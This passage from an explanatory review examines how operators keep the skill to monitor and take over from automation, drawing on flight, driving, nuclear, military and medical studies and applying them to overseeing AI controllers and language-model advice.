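People may also monitor better if they occasionally do the automated task themselves, even if nothing fails while they do it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation like the one used in the earlier complacency experiments. The automated task was engine monitoring, and participants worked for three half-hour sessions.

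In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes and then handed it back to the automation. In a second group, only people whose detection had been poor did so. For everyone else, the engine monitoring stayed automated throughout.

All of the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Both groups that had a manual period detected significantly more failures than before in the blocks after it, when the automation was running again. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it didn't test whether ten minutes of manual work would still help an operator the next day.

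The timing of manual control seems to matter too. In a later experiment, 24 pilots each flew a simulated one-hour flight with a busy start, a quiet middle and a busy end. One group monitored the engine by hand for ten minutes in the quiet middle and received help with steering in the busy phases. They detected more automation failures than a group with no such changes, and the advantage persisted through the last 20 minutes. A third group had the opposite schedule, with manual engine monitoring in the busy phases and steering help in the quiet one, and did no better than the group with no changes.

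Each group in the pilot experiment had only eight people, and the successful group also had help with steering, so its success can't be attributed to the manual period alone. Still, extra manual work plausibly helps less when people are already overloaded. On the distillation column, the obvious time for an AI-off session is a calm part of the shift, when a clumsy adjustment would also do the least damage.

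Bainbridge had proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift, mainly to preserve skill. The flight simulations suggest that these periods could also improve monitoring for a while. They may be cheaper than building a simulator, but they only suit tasks that people can still do safely by hand. Nobody could take over an AI agent's work if it involves thousands of steps an hour, and doing a small part by hand might not teach operators much about the rest.

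### Practising takeovers in automated cars

Researchers who study automated cars have tested something closer to a complete override drill. In conditional automation, the car drives itself and the driver may read or watch a video, but she has to take over when the car alerts her. She doesn't have to notice the problem by herself, so these experiments are better evidence about acting and continuing safely than about noticing a silent failure.

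*Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery* compared simple with more elaborate training for emergencies in a fully automated car, using 113 people in a driving simulator. Training shortened response times and reduced the number of times drivers pressed the pedals. Drivers with the elaborate training pressed the pedals less at the second and last failures than at the first, which suggests they were still learning from each one. Doing another task in the car slowed drivers' responses.

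Practice may help most the first time an operator has to intervene. In the simulator experiment in *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers Takeover Performance and Automation Trust*, some drivers read a description of takeover requests, some experienced them, some did both and some did neither. Preparation improved performance more in the first takeover than in the second, by which time even the unprepared drivers had experienced one. In Berlin, the students who had only received a warning caught up in much the same way after their first missed alarm.

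Preparation still matters even though its advantage shrinks quickly. A driver might need to take over in an emergency only once in several years, and that could be her first attempt. Many researchers give everyone a practice takeover before the experiment begins, which may make unprepared drivers look safer than they are.

*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested practice separately from explanation. The trial assigned 48 new drivers to three groups of 16. One group learned only how to operate the system. The second also discussed real crashes and learned about the system's limits, the effects of distraction, and the driver's legal responsibilities. The third had all of that plus practice at taking over.

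Both of the more extensive programmes made drivers look at the road and react sooner after a request. Practice also led drivers to scan a wider area, take fewer long glances away from the road and steer more smoothly. Several of these differences only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers measured many things, so some may not hold up in a larger trial.

Two differences may explain why the group without practice reacted faster even though a warning didn't work in the Berlin study. Discussing crashes and liability is much more than a warning, and the drivers only had to respond to an alert, while the Berlin students had to keep looking for a fault without an alert. Explanation may be enough to make people respond quickly to an alarm but not to keep them checking without one.

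### Practice does not always reduce trust

If failure training worked only by reducing trust, drivers who had practised takeovers should trust the automation less. The evidence for this is mixed. In the experiment with four kinds of preparation, drivers who had none reported the highest trust both before and after using the system, but trust rose in every group after use. A takeover request shows that the car has detected a situation it can't handle, so a successful takeover could reasonably reassure a driver. However, it doesn't give her experience of a car that gets into a dangerous situation without requesting a takeover.

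Wang and colleagues found no difference in trust between their three groups, even though the drivers who practised performed better. They suggest that practice improved skill rather than changing attitudes. In *Fully automated driving*, an experiment with 69 drivers, those who trusted the car more reacted more slowly in an emergency if they had received only simple practice, but this correlation did not appear among drivers with more elaborate practice. Good training may let people trust a system without becoming slow to take over, but a correlation in one group of about 35 and not in another is weak evidence for this.

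Reducing trust can also do harm. Wang and colleagues cite research in which teaching drivers about an automated system's limits made them less willing to rely on it or less interested in using it. If the system is safer than the driver most of the time, a course that discourages people from using it could cause more accidents than it prevents.

### What would carry over to advice from a language model?

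None of these experiments used a language model. Like the Berlin students, someone who asks a language model to summarise a contract or diagnose a fault receives advice that is usually right and has to decide how much of it to check. A reliance drill also resembles the training with false diagnoses. But the results might differ with language models for several reasons.

Language models can be wrong in more ways than the spacecraft aid. An answer may contain an invented source or a wrong calculation, or it may omit an important exception. If the effect of experience is as specific as it was in Berlin, a lawyer misled by an invented court case will check later citations but not later calculations. But these errors all appear in the same fluent text, so users may not think of them as separate functions, and distrust might spread as it did in Muir and Moray's study. To find out whether it does,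 a trial would have to test people on kinds of error they had not met in training.

Language model output is also harder to check than the diagnoses given to the Berlin students, who could verify most of them by opening two to four readings. In the 56-student experiment, students verified diagnoses of simple faults almost completely but were less thorough with complicated ones, which also required them to intervene in the system and see how it responded. The students with the most automated aid were particularly likely to skip those interventions. Verifying a long report from a language model can take about as much work as writing it. A user who has learned in a drill that the model makes mistakes may still not check its report if she has ten minutes and the check takes two hours.

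Users also learn less about these errors from real work. In the spacecraft simulation, students soon discovered a wrong repair because the fault remained, but a wrong clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years, if it is ever found. Users might never have the experience that helped the warned-only students catch up. That makes training with immediate feedback more valuable than it was in Berlin, as long as the planted errors resemble the ones the model makes.

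Finally, general suspicion can be mistaken for better judgment. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 5 are wrong. Before training, a user rejects 2 of the wrong answers and 3 of the 95 correct ones. After training, she rejects 4 of the wrong answers, but also 30 of the correct ones, almost a third. She has become more willing to reject any answer, while her sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones, has fallen from about 1.6 to 1.3.

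A trial of reliance drills needs to measure how often people reject correct advice and how long they spend checking it, as well as how many planted errors they catch. If a drill doubles the number of errors caught but makes using the AI slower than doing the work by hand, staff will probably stop checking as soon as the drill ends.

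## Do scripted drills teach judgment or only the script?

The students in the Berlin experiments never knew which of the aid's messages would be wrong. In a scripted drill, the operator knows what will fail and when, so she practises acting and continuing without the AI but gets hardly any practice at noticing or diagnosing a failure. Even the decision is easy, since nobody will blame her for stopping the AI when the drill calls for it.

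Repeating the drill will make the operator quicker, but partly because she has learned to act on a cue that a real fault won't provide. When the controller really fails, she will have to recognise the fault from a few odd readings and realise that the routine she practised is the right one before it can help her.

Scripted drills can also have operators rehearse the wrong problem. Airlines traditionally used engine trouble to teach pilots to reject a takeoff, which means stopping on the runway instead of flying. Engine trouble accounted for only 26 percent of the rejected takeoffs in a Boeing study described by Flight Safety Foundation (1993). Tyre and wheel failures caused 24 percent, and aircraft configuration problems caused 13 percent. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, pilots in a simulator quickly take the slightest abnormality during takeoff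 for an engine failure. That is a good guess in a simulator that mostly presents engine failures, but it would have been wrong for about three quarters of the rejected takeoffs in the Boeing study.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams gave eighteen Boeing 747 pilots three emergencies that airlines regularly train for. One was a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The others were a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots faced these events both as they had practiced them in training and in a less familiar form.

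The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way to emergencies presented in the familiar form. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots often struggled, and their responses varied widely. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, which summarises the experiment, reports that they also took longer to respond. An examiner who saw only the familiar versions would have passed all the pilots and learned little about which of them could recognise an emergency.

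Other pilots have had trouble following procedures just after being briefed on them. In one scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the stall recovery procedure from their briefing, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped. But no pilots flew a version of that scenario in which they expected the stall, so the difficulty may have come from the procedure itself rather than from surprise.

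Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, supplied the missing comparison. They also wanted to check that the pilots were surprised, which Casner and his co-authors had not reported doing. Twenty airline pilots first had a briefing on stall recovery and practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls, repeating the last situation until they succeeded. Each pilot then met an identical stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Half the pilots met the unexpected one first.

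For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot that it would happen as he crossed a landmark. For the unexpected one, they led him to believe that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the landmark, they asked him to rate how sick he felt on a scale placed low in the cockpit, and the stall began while he was looking at it. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each of four criteria.

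| Part of the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off automatic thrust first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Lower the nose enough, and for long enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when the stall was unexpected, six met the same number, and none met more. The pilots also took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, although some of that delay must come from looking away from the instruments. Surprise made the recoveries less orderly, but all the pilots recovered without coming close to the aircraft's safety limits.

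The pilots had practised the recovery earlier in the same session, so they had not forgotten it. Landman and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a frame, the understanding of a situation that a person uses to interpret new information. A pilot who expects a stall already has the right frame, but one who thinks he is in a study of illusions must discard that idea before he can recall the right procedure. One pilot said afterwards that he "had to switch" from a different mental image of the task. The pilots did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise condition, which suggests that fear was not the main problem.

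An operator on the distillation column would usually have more time to respond than a pilot in a stall, so two extra seconds might not matter. But she could misread the situation for much longer than that. If the AI has handled bad weather for a year, she may attribute the swinging level to rain and wait for the AI to correct it.

### Two ways to practise the same failures

If surprise disrupts a rehearsed response, drills might work better when they are less predictable. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO tested this in 2018 with 20 airline pilots, who flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Most knew light twin-engined aircraft, but this model was largely unfamiliar.

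All 20 pilots practised 14 short flights in which an engine or the rudder failed. The researchers told ten of them beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and gave them all the flights of one type before moving on to the next. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the types and varied the wind and the side, timing and severity of the failure. Before each new pair of flights, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong. After the first flight of the pair, they explained what had failed and how the pilots could deal with it.

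Both groups then flew a test at a different airport. The right engine gradually lost more than half its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each failure separately but never with both together, and nobody had shown them how to land in that condition.

The two failures interacted to make landing difficult. When one engine is weaker than the other, the uneven thrust turns and rolls the aircraft. The pilot can resist this with the rudder and the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll), but both need fast-moving air to work. With one engine out, they could not hold the aircraft straight below about 80 knots. A pilot who gets too slow will naturally add power, but that increases the imbalance. It is safer to keep the speed up until landing, or to use little power and descend more steeply.

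| Measure in the surprise test | Predictable practice | Varied practice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Power on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 56% | 19% | Yes |
| Share of the final stage spent using uneven throttle to steady the aircraft | 18% | 46% | Yes |
| Seconds taken to name the engine failure | 20.5 | 22.0 | No |
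| Seconds taken to name the rudder failure | 24.1 | 10.9 | No |
| How easy the events were to understand (1–5) | 3.10 | 3.95 | Yes |
| Surprise (1–5) | 3.10 | 2.50 | Yes |
| Startle (1–5) | 2.65 | 2.10 | No |

Of the eight pilots with predictable practice who missed the runway, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group added power when they lost control of the roll, which made the problem worse. The pilots with varied practice did not name the engine failure any sooner, but they handled its consequences much better. The two groups' times to name the rudder failure look very different, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it at all, so the comparison is weak.

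Varied practice took about as long as predictable practice, roughly half an hour at the controls, and pilots enjoyed both equally. The two groups' manual flying skill did not differ significantly before or after practice. If anything, the assignment of pilots may have favoured the predictable group, because the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with more experience of light twin-engined aircraft into it to balance the groups.

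### Did the pilots learn judgment?

Nine landings against two is a striking difference in such a small experiment, but it does not show that the pilots became better at handling surprises in general. Before the main test, everyone flew another flight with an unexpected fault, in which the airspeed indicator falsely showed the speed falling steadily. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault, and those with predictable practice took 136. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in surprise, startle and understanding.

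The researchers had expected this, because practice with uneven thrust teaches nothing about a false speed reading. With only nine usable times in each group, they could also have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result fits the Berlin experiments, in which experience with one kind of failure did not protect students from another. The pilots with varied practice seem to have understood uneven thrust well enough to deal with it in a new situation, which is a limited form of judgment.

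The pilots with varied practice had also trained on a wider range of cases. The right engine failed in the test, and in training they had kept flying after a right-engine failure four times. The pilots with predictable practice had never done so, because their right engine failed only on takeoffs they had to abort. Three of the pilots with varied practice had also lost control of the roll during training, which may have warned them of the danger. The difference in landings remained significant when the researchers excluded those three.

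The experiment cannot separate the benefit of not knowing what will fail from the benefit of meeting more versions of the failure. A drill designer may not need to separate the two, since an organisation can easily provide both.

### Why better practice can look worse

During training, the pilots with varied practice appeared to do worse. They took longer to identify the rudder failure both times it came up in a new pair of flights, and the engine failure the first time it came up in the approach flights. An airline that judged the two courses by speed in training would have chosen the predictable one.

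A pilot's speed in predictable practice is misleading because he already knows what to do. By the third identical flight, he can repeat what he did a few minutes earlier without asking why it worked. A pilot who doesn't know what will fail has to work out the problem each time, which is slower but is what he will have to do in a real emergency.

Varying the details should help a pilot see which of them matter. If the left engine always fails in a wind from the left, he may learn to react to the wind or to press the right pedal every time. When the side and the wind change, only the relationship between thrust, speed and control stays the same. Mixing different failures also gives him practice at choosing between responses. Mathematics teachers likewise mix types of problem on a page so that pupils cannot assume the last solution fits the next problem.

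For the same reason, a plant should judge its drills by how operators handle an unfamiliar version of a fault some time after practice has ended, rather than by how smoothly the drills go. Operators can be expected to make more mistakes in the first month after a switch to unannounced faults. The Delft pilots took their test soon after practising, so this experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

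### What Patriot crews had practised

The US Army's Patriot system tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. To override the system, its operators would have had to hold fire or stop it from firing.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) sees these deaths partly as a failure of training. In his account, crews rehearsed rote drills when they needed the expertise to judge whether the system was right. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. The think tank CNAS (2017), which published his report, attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

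The official findings support both descriptions. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not identifying false alarms. The inquiry listed training among several contributing factors. A US Defense Science Board review found that operators had learned to trust the system's software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks but not to the conditions in Iraq.

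Rote drills can harm judgment as well as leave it unpractised. If every target in a drill is a real threat, firing is always correct, and crews repeatedly practise agreeing with the machine. In signal detection terms, they learn to fire on very little evidence and to require a great deal before concluding that the system is wrong. A drill with some friendly aircraft wrongly labelled as missiles would give them a reason to question the label. It would also need many correctly labelled missiles, because a crew that hesitates over a real one could be killed.

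Nobody compared these crews with others who had trained differently. A crew with better training might also have fired, given a wrong classification, no identification signal and a minute to decide. The case therefore supports the claim that scripted training can leave a dangerous gap more strongly than the claim that varied training would have closed it.

The risk of practising agreement seems just as real for staff who approve an AI's recommendations. If an exercise teaches them to accept recommendations quickly and never includes a bad one, they practise approving without ever having to override.

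### When the procedure doesn't fit

Nuclear power plants rely heavily on detailed written procedures for emergencies. In principle, a crew that follows them doesn't need to fully diagnose the fault, because the procedures specify what to check and what to do next. In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) examined how much thinking crews still had to do.

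Crews from two plants faced variants of two emergencies in their training simulators. In one, the reactor lost cooling water through a connected system. In the other, the plant lost its normal way of removing heat from the reactor. Up to 11 crews from each plant took part in each emergency, and the researchers videotaped and analysed 38 cases in all.

Roth and colleagues found several cases where the procedures did not fully cover the situation. Crews worked out for themselves what was happening and planned a response. A crew that could only carry out the steps would have been less able to do this. The study therefore shows that crews need judgment, but it did not compare training methods, so it does not show which drills teach that judgment.

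*Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzier and colleagues, 1994), a related report for the same regulator, notes that nuclear training had traditionally concentrated on mastering formal procedures. The report focuses on severe accidents, where suitable procedures may not exist and staff need to assess the situation and plan for themselves.

Automation may make such gaps more common. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that "if-then" checklists can't keep up with the growing number of states an advanced aircraft can be in. They also expect surprising events to become rarer and less alike as automation improves. On the distillation column, the AI already handles the disturbances that operators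 used to correct by hand. The problems left for the operator will tend to be ones the AI's designers did not foresee, and the drill writers may not have foreseen them either.

Procedures are still useful, because an operator who improvises without knowing them is likely to miss a step that experts had time to work out. An operator who also knows what a procedure is meant to achieve can see when it isn't working. Drills could train operators both to follow a procedure and to notice when it fails by occasionally including a fault that the written procedure handles badly, then asking the crew when they noticed the mismatch.

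### What scripts do well

Some responses should be the same every time. A pilot in a stall has to lower the nose promptly, because the plane loses altitude while the pilot considers alternatives. The surprised pilots in the 2017 experiment needed to carry out the standard response, not a more creative one. Many of them had not mastered it, since 9 of the 20 failed to switch off the automatic thrust in time even when they knew a stall was coming. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that training to full proficiency might have made the recovery resistant to surprise. Such pilots might need more repetition of a fixed sequence.

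The equivalent on the distillation column is the sequence for taking the column back from the AI. The operator should be able to switch the controller off, confirm that she has control of the valves and check the safety interlocks without stopping to think. Varying the order of those steps has no benefit, and a slip could leave her believing she controls a valve that the AI is still moving.

Scripts also make grading fairer. If one candidate gets an obvious fault and another an obscure one, their results are a poor measure of who is more competent. With a standard scenario, examiners can apply the same criteria to everyone and compare this year's results with last year's. Aviation rules require fairly standard scenarios for the checks that qualify pilots to fly a type of aircraft. Pilots have good reason to want this standardization, since their licences depend on the results.

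But a standard scenario that everyone knows is a fair test of only part of the job. An examiner could instead choose at random from a set of similarly difficult faults and grade every candidate on the same things, such as how long she took to notice the fault, whether she identified it correctly and whether she made the column safe. To build such a set, someone has to try each fault on experienced operators to find out how difficult it is. A set of three would soon become another script, because operators would tell each other which faults to expect.

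Beginners may need the script first, because an unknown fault could overwhelm someone who has never run the column by hand and teach them little. The Delft researchers advised trainers to consider carefully how much variation to introduce and when. Their participants averaged more than 16 years as professional pilots, so the experiment doesn't show that novices would benefit similarly. A sensible order is to teach the response until operators can perform it reliably, then vary when they need it and how the fault appears.

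Overriding many AI systems takes very little practice. Rejecting a language model's answer takes one click, but working out that the answer is wrong may take an hour. A scripted drill that names the error in advance would leave almost nothing worth practising. Scripted drills are therefore most useful where taking over is a difficult physical or technical skill, and much less useful where the user only has to reject an answer.

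### Can people practise being surprised?

An unannounced fault in a simulator is still less surprising than one at work, because people go to a simulator expecting trouble. Landman and colleagues overcame this with an elaborate deception. They told pilots that the second half of the session would be about illusions, included questions about illusions in the preliminary questionnaire, and distracted the pilots at the critical moment. Pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall, compared with 1.4 for the expected one. But a training department could hardly repeat this deception every six months with the same staff.

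*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* describes a simulator experiment that used more scenarios meant to surprise pilots than to startle them, because the researchers expected that it would be hard to surprise enough of them. A loud bang can startle someone who knows a test is coming, but it is much harder to make her believe that nothing is going to happen.

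A drill may give operators useful practice in diagnosis even when they know it is a drill. The pilots who had varied practice at Delft knew that each new pair of flights would include a malfunction, but not which one. That uncertainty was apparently enough to make them work out what had failed.

Training may also help people manage the first moments after a shock. Gillen (2016), in *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect*, tested 40 two-pilot crews in a full flight simulator, in an emergency at either low or high altitude. Crews that had a briefing and some practice beforehand flew significantly better than the others. However, because they had just trained for a startling event, they probably expected one more than the others did. The result shows that preparation helps soon afterwards, but not that it would help on an ordinary flight a year later.

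Trainers can at least avoid making the timing predictable. If every two-hour session contains exactly one fault, an operator who has seen none after 110 minutes knows that it must come in the last ten, and one who has already dealt with it can relax. If the simulator instead has a one-in-twelve chance of starting a fault in each ten-minute period, sessions still average one fault, but operators cannot use the elapsed time to predict the next one. About 35 percent of sessions would then contain no fault, and about 26 percent would contain two or more.

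Managers may dislike paying for simulator sessions in which nothing goes wrong, although operators could use some of those sessions to run the column by hand. Even this schedule produces a fault every two hours on average, while the real controller may run for years without one. A simulator can make operators unsure what will fail and when, but it cannot easily recreate an ordinary shift on which they have no reason to expect a failure.

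## How fast do override skills fade, and how often must operators practise?

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within a day or so of training them. But an operator on the distillation column might practise taking over from the AI in January and not actually have to do it until November. How often she needs a drill depends on how quickly she forgets and how much she can forget and still take over successfully.

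### What a gap in practice does to a skill

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 results from studies that trained people on a task, gave them no practice for a while and then tested them again. On average, people scored 0.95 standard deviations lower after the gap. For a group of operators who averaged 80 points at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 10, a drop of that size would lower the average to about 70.

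People lost more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations), than on physical ones (0.75). The loss was much larger in studies that scored accuracy (1.00) than in those that scored speed (0.32). So an operator might respond almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes, which an instructor who only timed her would miss.

The review is a poor guide to how often people should practise. Average skill loss was 1.01 after gaps of one to seven days, but only 0.65 after gaps of one to three months. People don't recover a skill by waiting, so the studies with short gaps probably used tasks that are easier to forget or tests that were harder. Only three results covered gaps of more than a year, and their average loss was 1.27. The review also drew 88 percent of its data from laboratories.

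In the review, the average loss was 2.07 in the four results where the conditions of the final test differed from those of the training, and 0.94 where they stayed the same. This is worrying for drills because a real failure will usually differ from the drill in some way, but four results can't establish much.

A much larger meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates how the loss grows month by month. Without practice, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. If the column operator's accuracy follows the average, an annual drill comes much too late.

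That analysis only covers skills with a physical component, so it applies more to adjusting valves than to working out which sensor is wrong. Skills learned for work may also last longer than these averages suggest. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from training relevant to organisations, puts the average loss at 0.38 and finds no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. The safest reading of all three is that people lose a meaningful amount of skill within months, though the rate varies a lot by task.

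Continuing to train people after they first get a task right should help. Arthur and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a moderate benefit. They found hardly any in their own data, but the studies they pooled didn't vary the amount of extra practice much.

### Pilots who could still fly but lost track of the flight

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

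Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does most of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls) off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

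The pilots made few serious errors when they flew by hand, but 15 of the 16 made at least one significant mistake when they navigated without the computer. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. The pilots went wrong when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. They still knew how to use the equipment, since nearly all of them could tune a beacon and fly to it.

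The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then gave each pilot three such faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged behind | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
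| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't deal with it in time. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times while the airspeed readings were false. The equivalent on the column would be an operator who sees the level swinging and says so, but keeps adjusting the valves to match a faulty sensor.

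Seven of the pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults, in which case more frequent sessions of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

Switching off only part of the automation caused separate problems. Pilots climbing away from an abandoned landing missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic thrust, compared with 2 of 32 when they flew without the flight director. If a plant responds to a fault by limiting its AI to giving advice, its operators may need to practise that arrangement separately from running the column without AI.

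Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no record of their earlier skill, so they couldn't measure a loss directly. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instrument faults. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight did make more navigation errors. The researchers think that whether pilots keep the skill depends on whether they follow along while the automation navigates. But weaker pilots may find it harder to concentrate, and the researchers question how much people can improve at watching a system that seldom fails.

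### Recent practice against long experience

Total flying hours are a poor guide to how well an airline pilot flies by hand now. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups from a major European airline. The 27 long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours, but only 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days. The 30 short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 flying hours, with 16.6 landings in those 30 days.

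The researchers disabled the autopilot during the simulated flight, so each pilot had to land by hand. Seven of the captains (26 percent) strayed outside the limits for a licence test, compared with two of the first officers (7 percent). This result is closer to Casner and colleagues' than it looks, because Casner's team counted only large departures from course and the licence limits are stricter.

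The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) separated some of these differences by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted performance better than anything else, and recent practice predicted it much better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The airline had not assigned pilots to fleets at random, so another difference between the fleets could explain part of the gap.

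Weak manual flying has been found in the US as well as in Europe. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 US airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

To judge whether an operator can still run the column by hand, a plant manager would find it more useful to know when she last did it than that she did it for 20 years.

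### Doctors working without the AI again

The closest evidence from work with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, discuss a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several medical centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

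This is what we would expect if doctors' skill had decayed. But the study was observational, so, as Gan and Gan note, it can't separate a loss of skill from changes in the patients or in how hard the doctors tried.

If 40 percent of the patients had an adenoma in both periods, the share of those patients in whom doctors found one fell from 71 to 56 percent, a serious decline. If the share of patients with an adenoma instead fell from 40 to about 32 percent, the doctors were as good as before. We can't tell which happened from the detection rate alone.

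Reduced effort calls for a different remedy from lost skill. A doctor who has got used to the AI pointing things out may search less carefully when it is off, even though she can still recognise the growths. She might need a reminder or a slower schedule more than retraining. Researchers could introduce the AI at different centres in a random order to rule out changes that would have happened anyway. They could also test the same doctors on a fixed set of recordings before and after the AI arrives to learn about effort.

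Even with these doubts, a hospital shouldn't assume that its doctors are as good without the AI as they were before it came.

### Why an organisation might let the skill go

An organisation can know that skills fade and still decide to stop practising. Gan and Gan, an economist and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, show how this can happen in a model where staff and an automated checker both look for errors. The organisation bears the full harm of every missed error and chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total costs.

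The model measures ability with d′, the sensitivity from signal detection theory. When sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up as squares:

- d′² = 0.25 + staff skill + checker's contribution
- share of errors caught = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

The 0.25 is what people can manage without special training. Φ is the area under the normal curve to the left of a given value, and 1.645 is the cutoff that limits false alarms to 5 percent. Gan and Gan compare checkers that contribute 2.25, 6.25 and 16 while they work, and nothing when they fail. Staff lose 15 percent of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The table shows the organisation's state after a long period without a failure.

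| Checker | Routine practice kept | Staff skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later, still without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model whose numbers Gan and Gan chose to illustrate the mechanism. No real organisation has shown a drop from 99.3 to 21.5 percent.

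This happens because people can add little when a good checker is working. If staff with the low skill in the last row gained one more unit of skill, they would catch about 10 percentage points more errors with the weakest checker working, but only about 0.2 points more with the best. The extra unit would add about 16 points during a failure, but after any period in which the checker works, there is only a 3 percent chance that it will be down in the next. The organisation with the best checker therefore gives up routine practice and keeps a little cheap training.

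The organisation with the best checker has chosen well by its own standard, since over the long run it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only when the checker fails, missing 41.3 percent of errors compared with 23.0 percent. A regulator might still object, because an attacker could wait for a failure, or because whatever broke the checker may also have caused more errors. In the illustration, requiring that staff always be able to catch at least half of the errors by themselves would raise costs by about 15 percent with the best checker and would not raise them with the other two.

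The argument depends on the checker replacing human skill. Some tools make skill more valuable, for example by pointing an expert to an odd reading that a novice couldn't interpret. A better tool of this kind could be a reason to train people more. The organisation in the model also knows as soon as the checker fails and starts retraining immediately, which is why its staff recover so well. If the checker failed silently, the organisation wouldn't know to start retraining.

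### How much skill to keep in reserve

In that illustration, new training takes effect in the next period. Gan and Gan use a separate calculation to show what happens when the effect comes later.

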